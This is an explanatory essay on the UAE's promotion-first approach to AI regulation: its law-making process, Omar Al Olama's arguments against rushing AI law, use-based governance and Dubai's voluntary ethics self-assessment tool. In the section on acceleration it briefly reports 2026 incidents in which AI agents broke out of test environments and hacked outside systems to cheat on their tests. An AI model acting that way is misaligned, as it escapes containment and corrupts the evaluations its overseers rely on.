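# The UAE government's case for light-touch, promotion-first AI regulation

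## How the UAE governs AI and what it wants from it

Since 2019, officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates, have argued that governments should promote artificial intelligence first and should not rush to pass binding laws on it. The main advocate of this position is Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first AI minister in 2017. In October 2026, he told the broadcaster CNBC that the UAE would not slow down AI and that its rules were proactive without being restrictive, as Al Bayan reported in *عمر العلماء* (2026).

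### Who makes the law

Whether the UAE passes a law on AI is mostly up to its Cabinet. Under the constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, the Cabinet prepares federal bills and sends them to the Federal National Council, a chamber of 40 members from the seven emirates, which can approve, amend or reject them. A bill then goes to the President and to the Supreme Council, made up of the seven emirates' rulers, and the President signs it once the rulers have ratified it. The President and the rulers can enact a bill even if the chamber rejects it. The chamber may also debate a subject such as AI and recommend action, unless the Cabinet tells it that the debate would harm the country's high interests.

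The President and the Cabinet can also legislate more quickly by issuing a federal decree-law themselves when a matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is in recess. They must put it before the rulers within a week, and the Federal National Council hears of it at its next meeting. The UAE's 2021 rules on personal data and on cybercrime are both decree-laws. Cabinet decisions, which include the detailed regulations that carry out a law, rank below laws and decree-laws, and the decisions of single ministers rank below those of the Cabinet.

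So gridlock does not explain why the UAE has no AI act. The Cabinet could probably get one enacted quickly if it wanted to, and parliament cannot force one on it. Laws also seem fairly easy to revise. In *Ministry of State for FNC Affairs Hosts Interactive Meeting on Federal Legislations* (2020), the ministry describes a public session where the legislative expert Ahmed Al Shehhi counted the ease of making, amending and repealing laws among the advantages of legislation. This matters for any argument against rushing to regulate, because a mistaken rule does less lasting damage where the government can easily change it.

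The emirates keep every power that the constitution does not assign to the federation. The federal list includes telecommunications, education, public health, banking, company law, intellectual property and the main criminal and civil codes, but not AI. The federation can still regulate AI through those subjects, and an emirate can make its own rules for the rest, though federal law prevails in a conflict. Each emirate has its own procedure for making laws. In Ras Al Khaimah, for example, government departments propose a law, a committee drafts it and the Ruler signs it, according to the Ras Al Khaimah Government's *Law-making process*. Dubai used this freedom in 2019 to issue its own AI ethics principles.

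In an ordinary UAE free zone, foreigners can own a company outright and the zone's authority sets many of the rules, but federal law still governs matters such as immigration and crime, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025). The two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market, also have their own civil and commercial law and their own English-language courts. The DIFC Courts' *Federal Law* traces this to a 2004 federal statute that exempted financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law but not from criminal law. A new decree-law, which Emirates 24|7 reported in *UAE issues new Federal Decree-Law on financial free zones* (2026), lets firms based in these zones serve customers on the mainland, according to Jain (2026) in *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*.

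A company's obligations when it uses AI therefore depend partly on where in the UAE it operates. The DIFC's data protection law, for instance, has covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems since a 2023 amendment, but only inside the DIFC.

### Who speaks for the government on AI

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is the UAE's vice president and prime minister, so he heads the Cabinet, which prepares federal bills. He is also the Ruler of Dubai, the emirate that has been most active in issuing AI guidance. He announces the large initiatives, while Al Olama explains and defends the policy.

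Al Olama's brief has grown since 2017. According to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, he took on the digital economy and remote work in 2020 and became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which oversees the national AI strategy. In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed put him in charge of a new federal authority for AI and data, whose tasks include both developing legislation and raising AI's contribution to the economy, as Ata (2026) reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*.

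This arrangement has the advantage that the person who would propose a rule knows the technology and has influence with the prime minister. But the official best placed to notice that promotion has gone too far is also responsible for promotion.

### What "light-touch" means, and what the UAE has not copied

*Binding law* means rules that courts or regulators can enforce with penalties, such as a federal decree-law. *Soft law* means principles, charters and guidelines that state expected conduct but carry no penalty of their own. *Light-touch regulation* means relying on soft law, existing statutes and narrow rules instead of a general AI act. *Promotion-first* means that the government treats the spread of AI and investment in it as the main goal of policy, and adds restrictions where someone has shown a need for them.

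Under the UAE's light-touch approach, AI is still subject to existing laws. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, finds no dedicated AI law in force or forthcoming, though the latest dated item in its guide is from April 2025. According to the guide, the data protection decree-law covers AI systems that process personal data, the cybercrime law creates liability for unauthorised access and misuse of data, and a 2018 law provides interim licences for innovative projects. The closest the guide comes to describing forthcoming legislation is a plan to use AI to help draft laws in general.

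The European Union (EU), by contrast, passed a general AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission explains in *AI Act* that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes duties on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. Regulators can enforce these rules with penalties.

As of December 2026 the Act applies only in part. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Most of the other rules began to apply in August 2026. The high-risk rules did not, because the EU amended the Act that summer. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk rules will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028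 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The UAE has no such rules for high-risk uses, so for now the difference is that the EU has scheduled them.

The EU also promotes AI. The Commission presents the AI Act as one part of a package that includes an action plan and "AI factories". The UAE differs in promoting AI without a general AI law.

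### The National AI Strategy 2031

The fullest statement of what the government wants from AI is its national strategy. The UAE Government (2024) dates the launch to October 2017, and among the aims it lists are better government performance and first place in AI investment. The detailed document, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, came later. Its drafters write of the summer of 2018 as past and of the 2019 World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, as still to come. They set out eight objectives:

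1. Build a reputation as an AI destination, with a national brand and a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies.
2. Strengthen priority sectors by deploying AI in them, through pilot projects in energy, logistics, tourism, health care and cybersecurity.
3. Develop an "ecosystem" of AI firms, with a start-up accelerator and incentives for foreign companies.
4. Adopt AI across government services.
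5. Attract and train talent, including all senior government leaders and a third of the country's science and engineering graduates each year.
6. Bring in research capability, with a virtual institute and visits by leading researchers.
7. Provide the data and infrastructure that would make the country a test bed for AI.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

Seven of the eight objectives are mainly about promotion, though the seal in the first is a mild form of quality control and the seventh touches on privacy. The eighth is also partly about promotion, since one of its stated purposes is a legal environment that supports innovation and the adoption of AI.

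The headline economic figure is up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra output, an increase of 26%. It is better read as a ceiling than a forecast, because the drafters assumed that every industry automates as far as the technology of the time allowed. They also cite an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI will add 353 billion dirhams to the economy by 2030, or 13.6% of GDP. The drafters themselves call the similarity between the two numbers "almost a coincidence", because PwC worked from average yearly productivity growth and they worked from the effects of specific technologies in each industry.

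They offer no comparable estimate of the harm AI might do in the UAE, which is a real gap because the policy rests on weighing lost benefits against prevented harm. The only domestic harm they quantify is job disruption. Automation may affect almost 300,000 government and administrative jobs, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals, though they caution that such predictions may prove wrong. They propose training and career advice, with no limits on automation, which broadly fits a promotion-first approach.

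### What Objective 8 commits the government to

The eighth objective opens with the concession that the speed of AI development makes governance hard and that AI innovation can create risks to society. It then sets out three proposals.

The first is a National Governance Review. The Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, whose members represent all seven emirates, would review the country's approach to data management, ethics and cybersecurity. It would also study the best foreign legislation and the global risks from AI. The AI strategy is most concrete about cybersecurity. It warns that without a national cybersecurity strategy, protection would grow piecemeal and leave gaps, and it cites expert bodies in the United States and France as models. But it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the council to publish its findings or make recommendations. The council is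 also not a detached reviewer, since its main job under Objective 4 is to find places where government can use AI.

The second is a global roundtable on how governments should handle AI, which brought together more than 100 experts at the World Government Summit in February 2018. The minister's office was preparing a second round for the 2019 summit with UNESCO, the OECD and other international bodies, whose working groups would report to a panel of technology ministers.

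The third is an intergovernmental panel on AI. In March 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The UAE offered to help found it. The drafters come closest to discussing binding rules here, because they hoped the panel, which did not yet exist, would give future regulation a framework "in a more tangible and enforceable manner".

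In these commitments, the government undertakes to review, to convene and to help build an institution abroad, but it does not promise a law. Elsewhere in the strategy, it expects governance to begin with pilot projects, and experience from them should lead to "useable guidelines for values-driven AI", which are soft law. In his foreword, Al Olama groups legislation with investment and test beds as ways for the state to support innovation. He adds that being prepared for AI means far more than passing laws in response to change.

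There is a reasonable case for piloting AI before writing rules for it, because officials who have run a system in a hospital or a port should write better rules than officials who have only read about one. But this depends on somebody collecting the lessons from the pilots and turning them into rules, which was the review's job.

The government does not appear to have published any outcome of the review. The council survived, and a binding data protection decree-law followed in 2021 in one of the areas the review was supposed to examine, but it is unclear whether the review contributed to it. The OECD keeps a public database of national AI policies. Its entry on the *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), which an OECD analyst last updated in December 2025, lists the strategy as active and never evaluated. The only text the entry gives under mechanisms for coordination between governments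 is the strategy's paragraph proposing the intergovernmental panel, written some seven years earlier.

Al Olama has continued to pursue the objective internationally. In July 2026 he spoke for the UAE at the United Nations' global dialogue on AI, where he told delegates that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

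## The argument against rushing AI law

The UAE's lack of a general AI act is a choice, and officials have given reasons for it in speeches and interviews since 2019, though rarely all at once. Put in order, they make an argument with four steps:

1. **AI is too immature for fixed rules.** Aisha bin Bishr, director general of Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital-government office, said this in January 2019.
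2. **Officials must understand AI before they regulate it.** Al Olama said this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024.
3. **Over-regulation does lasting damage.** Al Olama made this case most fully in November 2023. *Over-regulation* here means rules whose cost in lost benefits exceeds the harm they prevent.
4. **The state should therefore pursue "acceleration".** Al Olama called this the UAE's ethos in April 2025.

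The "therefore" is a reconstruction. Al Olama presented acceleration as an ethos rather than the conclusion of an argument, but the other three claims are the best support he has given for it.

### Immature technology and uninformed officials

At the launch of Dubai's AI ethics toolkit, bin Bishr said governments, NGOs and companies understood that AI needed regulation, but that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules" (Smart Dubai, 2019). In the meantime, she said, regulators should begin learning how to oversee AI without stifling innovation. Al Olama's version of the argument, from a CNBC interview, became the title of Arabian Business' *UAE is against 'regulating tech for the sake of regulating'*. Bin Bishr's version is the one worth testing, because hardly anyone would defend regulating for its own sake.

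The EU's delay to its high-risk rules gives her some support, since unfinished technical standards were one cause of it.

But bin Bishr did not explain what a mature field would look like, and AI has not stabilized since 2019. MITSMR Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reports that in July 2026 the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was advancing faster than researchers could fully understand it or governments could regulate it. If rules have to wait until the field stops changing, they may never be written. Her argument also applies only to *fixed* rules, not to laws that are easy to amend, as the UAE's seem to be.

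At the same launch, Smart Dubai also worried that ambiguity about AI ethics could suppress innovation, because organisations might hold back research when they are unsure what the government will do later. So the absence of rules can also deter innovators. The toolkit was supposed to reduce that uncertainty, but companies cannot learn from voluntary guidance what a future law will forbid.

At Davos, Al Olama said that international collaboration on AI was key because countries could not regulate it in isolation, but that officials had to get educated first. Some players, he said, were "approaching this with ignorance", according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. His argument is sensible up to a point, since legislators who don't know how a chatbot differs from a credit-scoring system will probably write bad rules for both.

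The argument's main weakness is that ignorance is as much a reason for caution about using AI as about regulating it. An official who does not understand a system well enough to write rules for it does not understand it well enough to put it in charge of benefits or licences. Yet the UAE has promoted AI in government since 2017, while its officials were still learning. Regulation can also help officials learn, since a duty to report accidents or test results gives them information they would otherwise have to ask companies for. Al Olama's point should count for less in the UAE than almost anywhere else, because the country has had an AI minister for nine years.

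### The printing press

The argument rests mainly on the claim that over-regulation does lasting damage, which Al Olama defends with history. In September 2019 he told an interviewer that the failure to adopt the printing press in the 16th century had set back the Middle East's economic development by two centuries, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE minister draws on the past to seize possibilities of AI future*. He added that the only thing that might stop the UAE in AI was "fear of ambiguity, fear of the future".

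*World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Al Olama told the story in full at a business forum in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his account, three groups went to the Ottoman sultan, whom Hetzner identifies as Selim I. Calligraphers wanted their jobs protected. Religious scholars feared that people would print false versions of the Quran. The sultan's advisers, who did not know what printing would do, proposed to ban it, watch what happened in other societies and then reconsider. "The Middle East banned it for 200 years," Al Olama said. He matched the complaints to present-day worries about AI: job losses, misinformation and fear of the unknown.

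There was probably no such ban. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017) traced the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Her former teacher Ann Blair (2023) writes in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* that various authors mention four bans, but Schwartz could find only two decrees about printing, and neither prohibited it. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody should prevent European booksellers from selling Arabic books in the empire. In 1727 Ahmed III authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print books in Istanbul.

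Schwartz found the earliest claim of a ban in a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote that two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death, but gave no evidence. About a century later Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, denied that the Ottomans prohibited printing, though he noted that people commonly believed they did. Hetzner's date of 1515 for the ban comes from a late 18th-century official at the French royal library, who cited manuscript notes that are now unknown. Schwartz suspected that this claim also came from Thevet. The story suited almost everyone who repeated it, because Europeans could cite it as proof of Eastern inferiority and Ottoman modernisers could use it to argue for limiting the influence of religion.

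In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz writes that the sources available today "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing". A lost decree is conceivable, but a minister who wants to base policy on a ban needs better evidence than Thevet's account.

There is also evidence against the idea that calligraphers and religious scholars were natural enemies of printing. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) finds that both groups were indispensable to the state press in Istanbul in the early 19th century. Scholars edited and corrected the texts, and calligraphers made printed pages attractive to readers who were used to manuscripts. The people who revived the press after Müteferrika died in 1747 were mostly senior religious scholars. This evidence comes from the 18th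 and 19th centuries, so it can't show what calligraphers wanted in 1515.

Al Olama is right about the delay. Schwartz notes in *Book history, print, and the Middle East* that printing became commonplace in Europe from the early 16th century but took off in the Middle East only in the 19th. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that the sultans restricted printing in Arabic script because it threatened the religious authorities, whose support made the sultans' rule legitimate. This is the explanation that helps Al Olama most. If they are right, the state did hold the technology back, but to protect its own power rather than out of excessive caution about the technology.

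The history after 1727 fits his lesson less well. The decree of that year listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would "become numerous", according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. Since the government had permitted printing and even promoted it somewhat, something other than prohibition was holding it back.

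The only actual restriction was narrow. According to Başaran, the religious ruling that accompanied Müteferrika's press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, Quranic commentary and the sayings of the Prophet, and appointed three scholars to check the accuracy of everything else. Blair notes that Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, the 19th-century historian who first wrote about Ottoman printing, blamed the exclusion of religious books for slowing the spread of the press. Al Olama could therefore tell a better-sourced, if less dramatic, story about a partial rule that may have shut printers out of an important market, though nobody knows how much of the delay the rule caused.

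### Britain's motor rules

*Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry* (Abbas, 2025) reports that Al Olama used a different example in April 2025, the over-regulation of the British car industry in the 1800s. These restrictions did exist. Parliament's Locomotive Act of 1861 let steam-powered road vehicles travel at 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns. The 1865 Act cut these limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and drivers of horses. An 1878 amendment dropped the flag and shortened the distance to 20 yards. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, which government regulations lowered to 12.

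The example supports Al Olama better than the printing press does, but it doesn't quite prove his point. Parliament passed the 1865 Act to regulate heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. There was no car industry to over-regulate, since Karl Benz didn't build his petrol car until twenty years later. The failure came when light cars appeared and Parliament took about a decade to exempt them. A government could avoid that mistake by never making rules, but it could also revise them promptly or write them for a kind of use from the start.

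The damage was also fairly short-lived. French and German manufacturers took an early lead, plausibly helped by the Acts, but Britain became one of Europe's largest car producers between the world wars.

### From a ban to a milder rule

Even if a sultan had banned printing for 200 years, it would not follow that a modern AI law would do similar harm. A ban takes away every benefit of a technology, while a requirement to test hiring software for bias takes away only the benefits of tools that fail the test or cost too much to test. The harm from a ban is at most an upper limit on the harm from a milder rule, and is little help in estimating how much harm a particular rule would do.

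The best reply is that a rule can have the effect of a ban. Britain never banned cars, but limiting them to walking pace removed their main advantage over horses. Similarly, an AI law that requires heavy paperwork could leave a product legal but make it impossible for a small company to sell. Officials may also underestimate the harm their rules do, because accidents are easier to see than inventions that were never made.

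This reply is a good reason to examine proposed rules closely, but not to avoid them. Lawmakers can usually ask in advance whether a company that complies could still offer what makes its product worth having. The 1865 Act fails that test for light cars, but the EU's ban on social scoring leaves nearly all other AI untouched. The UAE is also probably less likely than other countries to overlook benefits lost to regulation, given Al Olama's economic brief.

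The sultan's advisers in Al Olama's story wanted to see what happened to other societies before deciding. Ironically, the UAE is doing much the same with legislation by leaving Europe to discover the drawbacks of a general AI act. This may well be wise, but if so, waiting for evidence from abroad cannot be foolish in itself. Whether it is wise depends on how much the country loses while it waits.

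### Acceleration

In a keynote to officials and experts on the opening day of Dubai AI Week, Al Olama said that everyone talks about innovation and regulation, but the UAE had adopted another paradigm, "acceleration". He said the country should concentrate on speeding up the use of AI in the best way possible, and should not "compromise regulation for the sake of innovation". He wanted AI to be "frictionless" and every new company in the country to be "AI-first", according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*.

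Accelerating AI deployment does not follow from the earlier claims. A government could accept that AI is immature, that officials do not yet understand it and that bad rules do lasting harm, and still decide to deploy AI slowly. To justify acceleration, Al Olama needs the further claim that a country loses more by adopting AI late than by regulating it late. That may be true for a small, rich state that hopes to attract AI companies and can copy other countries' rules later. It is much less clear for uses where mistakes are hard to undo.

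Removing friction can also conflict with keeping regulation intact, because many safeguards, such as testing before release, human review and the right to appeal, slow a system down. They are often worth the delay. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026) that companies' voluntary commitments are only a start, and that safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. Nguyen points to reports from the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. If such incidents make people distrust AI, a country that wants rapid adoption also has reason to want enforceable rules.

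In his 2023 speech, Al Olama summed up the UAE's approach to one kind of friction, the fear of losing work, as "reskill, retool, and retire". Workers whose jobs disappear would train for different ones, those who keep their jobs would get AI tools, and those too old to retrain could retire early. This is a fair alternative to restricting the technology, since the calligraphers in his story got a ban because nobody offered them anything else. It doesn't address the other two fears in the story, misinformation and the unknown.

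### The warnings about waiting

Al Olama has also warned repeatedly about regulating too late. In October 2023, seven weeks before he told the story of the calligraphers, he asked an audience in Dubai whether the world could wait 20 years to govern AI. "I think it's going to be too late," he said, as reported in Cabral's *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. His biggest fear was that governments would take too long, and he gave AI-powered drones as an example of what could go badly wrong. In the same speech he insisted that governments can govern only the uses of AI, not AI itself.

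A year later he said there was no time to wait for AI "to get out of hand". This time his historical example was social media, according to Alomar's *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*. He said it had been a problem in 2007 and 2008, but governments were only now discussing solutions, after it had affected politics and mental health. He called for proactive rules and asked the media to keep the subject in public view so that governments could do more.

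In April 2025, two days after the acceleration speech, he described himself as "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" but said the UAE wanted to be a hub for AI acceleration, not regulation, Abbas reports.

These statements don't contradict each other outright. A government can avoid both rushing and waiting 20 years, and can reject a general AI act while making early rules for drones. The timing of the speeches also suggests that he holds both views at once.

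The social media example is nonetheless a serious problem for the argument. In 2008 Facebook was four years old, as ChatGPT is now. Few officials understood social media, the industry was changing quickly, and a strict law might well have driven companies elsewhere. Every reason UAE officials give for holding back on AI would have applied then, yet Al Olama himself thinks holding back was a mistake. Social media is also much closer to AI than the 16th-century printing press is, because it is a recent digital product that a few large companies spread across the world within years. The UAE seems to have learned the lesson for social media itself. MITSMR Middle East notes that it recently became the first Arab country to bar children under 15 from the platforms. The ban came long after Al Olama thinks governments should have acted.

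He has not offered a way to tell when it is time for a rule. He could name a kind of incident, a level of capability or a number of people affected. Without a criterion like these, "not yet" and "before it's too late" could both apply to almost any date.

### The minister's position in 2026

In 2026 he put more weight on oversight, without giving up on speed. In July he told the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that technology must serve "the many … not just the few", and that without deliberate governance AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of economic and technological power. According to MITSMR Middle East, he proposed remedies including stronger international institutions and independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI across borders. Judicial mechanisms are of little use without rules to apply, so his proposal goes well beyond voluntary principles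 and is firmer than the governance the UAE has adopted for AI in general at home.

In his October 2026 CNBC interview, he described the UAE's attitude as cautious optimism. He said that the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic and that people were greatly exaggerating what AI systems can do. He acknowledged risks but dismissed doom scenarios, and said the UAE would not ask companies to stop progress. Nguyen, by contrast, treats the same year's security incidents as a reason for enforceable standards.

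He was harder on the companies. Al Bayan reports that he objected to them calling themselves "labs", because the word suggests non-profit bodies working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. He thought the debate should be about holding them accountable. He added that no other country has rules like the UAE's, which he described as proactive but unrestrictive, and that these rules keep the technology under control and stop it spreading misinformation.

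That last claim is hard to assess because Al Bayan's account does not identify the rules. If he meant existing statutes such as the data protection and cybercrime decree-laws, they carry penalties, but most countries have something similar. Accountability also requires more than stating expectations. Someone has to define a company's obligations, check whether it has met them and impose consequences if it has not, and rules enforced this way restrict the company at least a little.

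The following week he applied a similar standard to AI, saying that it must earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gets wider powers to make decisions, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*. The government will soon test this standard, because it wants AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, to deliver half of federal services within two years. Emarat Al Youm (2026), in *عمر العلماء*, reports that a federal "control tower" records the agents' actions and decisions so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously. This safeguard is more concrete than anything in his earlier speeches, though the government is still auditing its own systems.

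He went even further on weapons, calling for clear controls to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch missiles. He urged states to move from discussion to definite commitments with deadlines, and warned that without international agreement, accidents could destroy trust in the technology. He no longer treats the immaturity of AI as a reason to wait, at least for weapons.

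## Voluntary principles and rules for particular uses

Al Olama has long held that governments can regulate only the applications of AI. "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," he told an audience in Dubai in October 2023, according to Cabral. He argued that AI is not one tool, so a self-driving car needs very different rules from a language model. The Dubai Future Foundation's official account of the talk, *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*, reports that he also called the global discussion of AI governance a "non-starter" and proposed governing "the use cases" instead.

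*Use-based governance* means making rules for particular applications, such as self-driving cars, rather than for AI as a whole. It is probably the most defensible part of the UAE's position, though it is harder to apply to general-purpose models.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

Regulating AI by its use works well for systems built to do one job. A regulator can decide what good credit scoring is, test a system against past loans and hold the lender to the result. A language model is harder to regulate this way, because the same model can screen job applicants, draft contracts and write bedtime stories. Yet Al Olama listed both driving and language models as areas for governance, though only driving is a use, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Gen AI is not a silver bullet to society's problems*.

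Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, see this generality as a reason to regulate uses. A rule for the model itself has to cover everything people do with it, and those uses often have only technical features in common, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it. Regulators can measure these features easily, but they are poor guides to harm. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, likewise want national plans to treat AI as many things rather than one and to include strategies for each sector. Unlike Al Olama, Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look at the whole chain of risk behind a use, which can lead back to the company that built the model.

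*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows why that condition matters. In the paper's mathematical model, a model maker brings a technology to safety level β₀, and an application developer then raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, the model maker's profit is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² and the developer's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the model maker's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set each company's cost of making the technology safer.

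In an invented example, the two companies split the revenue equally, with r = 4 and both costs equal to 1. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, the product reaches level 2 and the model maker earns 4 − 1 = 3. If a regulator requires only the developer to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.6, the model maker can add nothing, leave the developer to supply all 1.6 units and collect 3.2 at no cost. This is more than 3, so the model maker stops investing and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off.

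The result is stylised because it treats safety as a single number that customers pay for, and it probably overstates the danger for the UAE. The largest model makers sell worldwide and are unlikely to cut their safety budgets because one small country regulates the businesses that use their models. The UAE can also benefit from the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. In that case, however, its use-based approach works partly because another government regulates the models.

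Fast Company Middle East reports that Al Olama illustrated his point with electricity. Governments have separate rules for appliances and house wiring, but they also regulate power stations and the grid, where one fault can reach every customer. A flaw in a widely used AI model can spread in a similar way.

A general AI act can still set different rules for different uses. The EU's act covers AI in general, but most of its duties depend on how a system is used. Al Olama's claim is therefore an argument against a single set of requirements for every AI system, which hardly anyone proposes, and not against a general act.

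### Dubai's principles of 2019

Before it had rules for many uses, the UAE had principles for all of them. Dubai's came first, in January 2019. Song (2023), in *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*, lists them under four headings:

- **Ethics:** AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent and as explainable as technically possible.
- **Security:** They should be safe, secure and controllable by humans, and should not be able to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously.
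- **Humanity:** They should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for a future with increasingly intelligent systems.
- **Inclusiveness:** Governance should be global, everyone should share the benefits, and AI should respect dignity, freedom and privacy.

Dubai issued detailed guidelines only for the ethics heading, so it told developers how to look for bias in their data but gave no comparable instructions for keeping a system under human control. Smart Dubai consulted seven public bodies, including the health and transport authorities, and companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google, which were among those the guidelines were meant to influence.

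The guidelines and the online questionnaire that goes with them, Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, are voluntary. A developer or operator completes the questionnaire in three steps.

First, the organisation describes its system and classifies the decisions the system makes as non-significant, significant or critical. The federal government later adapted Dubai's guidelines for the whole country, and the UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022) defines the terms. A significant decision can seriously affect at least one person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, such as making an employee redundant. A critical decision has a very large impact or especially high stakes, such as a court ruling in a case that carries a life sentence. Many small decisions can also be significant together, such as a popular website's choices about what to show its users.

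Next, the organisation rates itself on each guideline that applies to that class of decision. "Should" marks a strong recommendation and "should consider" a moderate one. The organisation scores 1 point for full performance, 0.7 for partial performance and 0 for none.

Finally, the tool multiplies each guideline's points by its recommendation level, adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total. Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% "decent" and one from 50% to 70% moderate. Below 50%, the organisation should do more before it goes ahead.

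Suppose a bank assesses a system that decides on loans. Smart Dubai's explanation gives no numbers for the recommendation levels, so assume 2 for "should" and 1 for "should consider", and suppose that only six guidelines apply:

| Guideline | Assumed weight | Self-rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the data for bias | 2 | Full (1) | 2.0 |
| Check decisions as strictly as a human's | 2 | Full (1) | 2.0 |
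| Tell applicants that AI made the decision | 2 | Partial (0.7) | 1.4 |
| Let applicants challenge the decision | 2 | None (0) | 0.0 |
| Consider keeping records of the training data | 1 | Full (1) | 1.0 |
| Consider explaining the system in plain language | 1 | Full (1) | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **7.4** |

The bank scores 74%, which is "decent", although a customer it wrongly refuses has no way to object. The tool would alert the bank that it offers no appeal, because the guideline on appeals is a "should", but the bank could ignore the alert.

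Oddly, the formula also gives exactly 70% to an organisation that rates itself "partial" on everything, whatever the weights. "Not applicable" earns 0, the same as doing nothing, so a developer who honestly marks a guideline as irrelevant seems to lose points. Smart Dubai warns that even a score of 100% doesn't mean a system is fully ethical.

Smart Dubai told users of its ethics self-assessment tool that it would not audit, check or regulate the results "during this time". The federal copy, the UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, has the same sentence. A private, unchecked score can still help a conscientious team, but it gives a customer or a court no reason to trust the system.

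### Who used the tool

Organisations applied the tool to 18 AI projects in its first year, according to Smart Dubai (2020). Fifteen were from Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority. Smart Dubai's own AI Lab had developed the other three with public bodies, and one of these was a system to detect when emergency patients were deteriorating. All 18 came from government, though the guidelines were also for private companies. Song's case study, written at Dubai's digital authority three years later, still gives the first-year figures.

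The transport authority had made the toolkit mandatory for all its AI systems. It reported that the toolkit had helped staff find ethical gaps they had previously missed, which is the best evidence that the toolkit does some good. The authority's experience also suggests that organisations use it when they are required to.

Officials defended guidelines by arguing that AI was too immature for fixed laws, and that without common guidance every organisation would make up its own ethics. Younus Al Nasser, Smart Dubai's assistant director general, hoped the guidelines would become a blueprint for "pragmatic AI laws and regulations", but Collinge, a Smart Dubai adviser writing in 2019, saw "no clear path to hard(er) regulation". He noted the criticism that such principles are too broad to be meaningful and did not entirely disagree with it.

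The federal guidelines of 2022 are more demanding. They recommend external audits of AI used for critical decisions, a human check on life-and-death decisions, and a way for people to challenge significant decisions about them. They also advise organisations to investigate and redress harm through "strong enforcement mechanisms", but they create no such mechanisms and are explicitly non-binding.

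### The 2024 Charter

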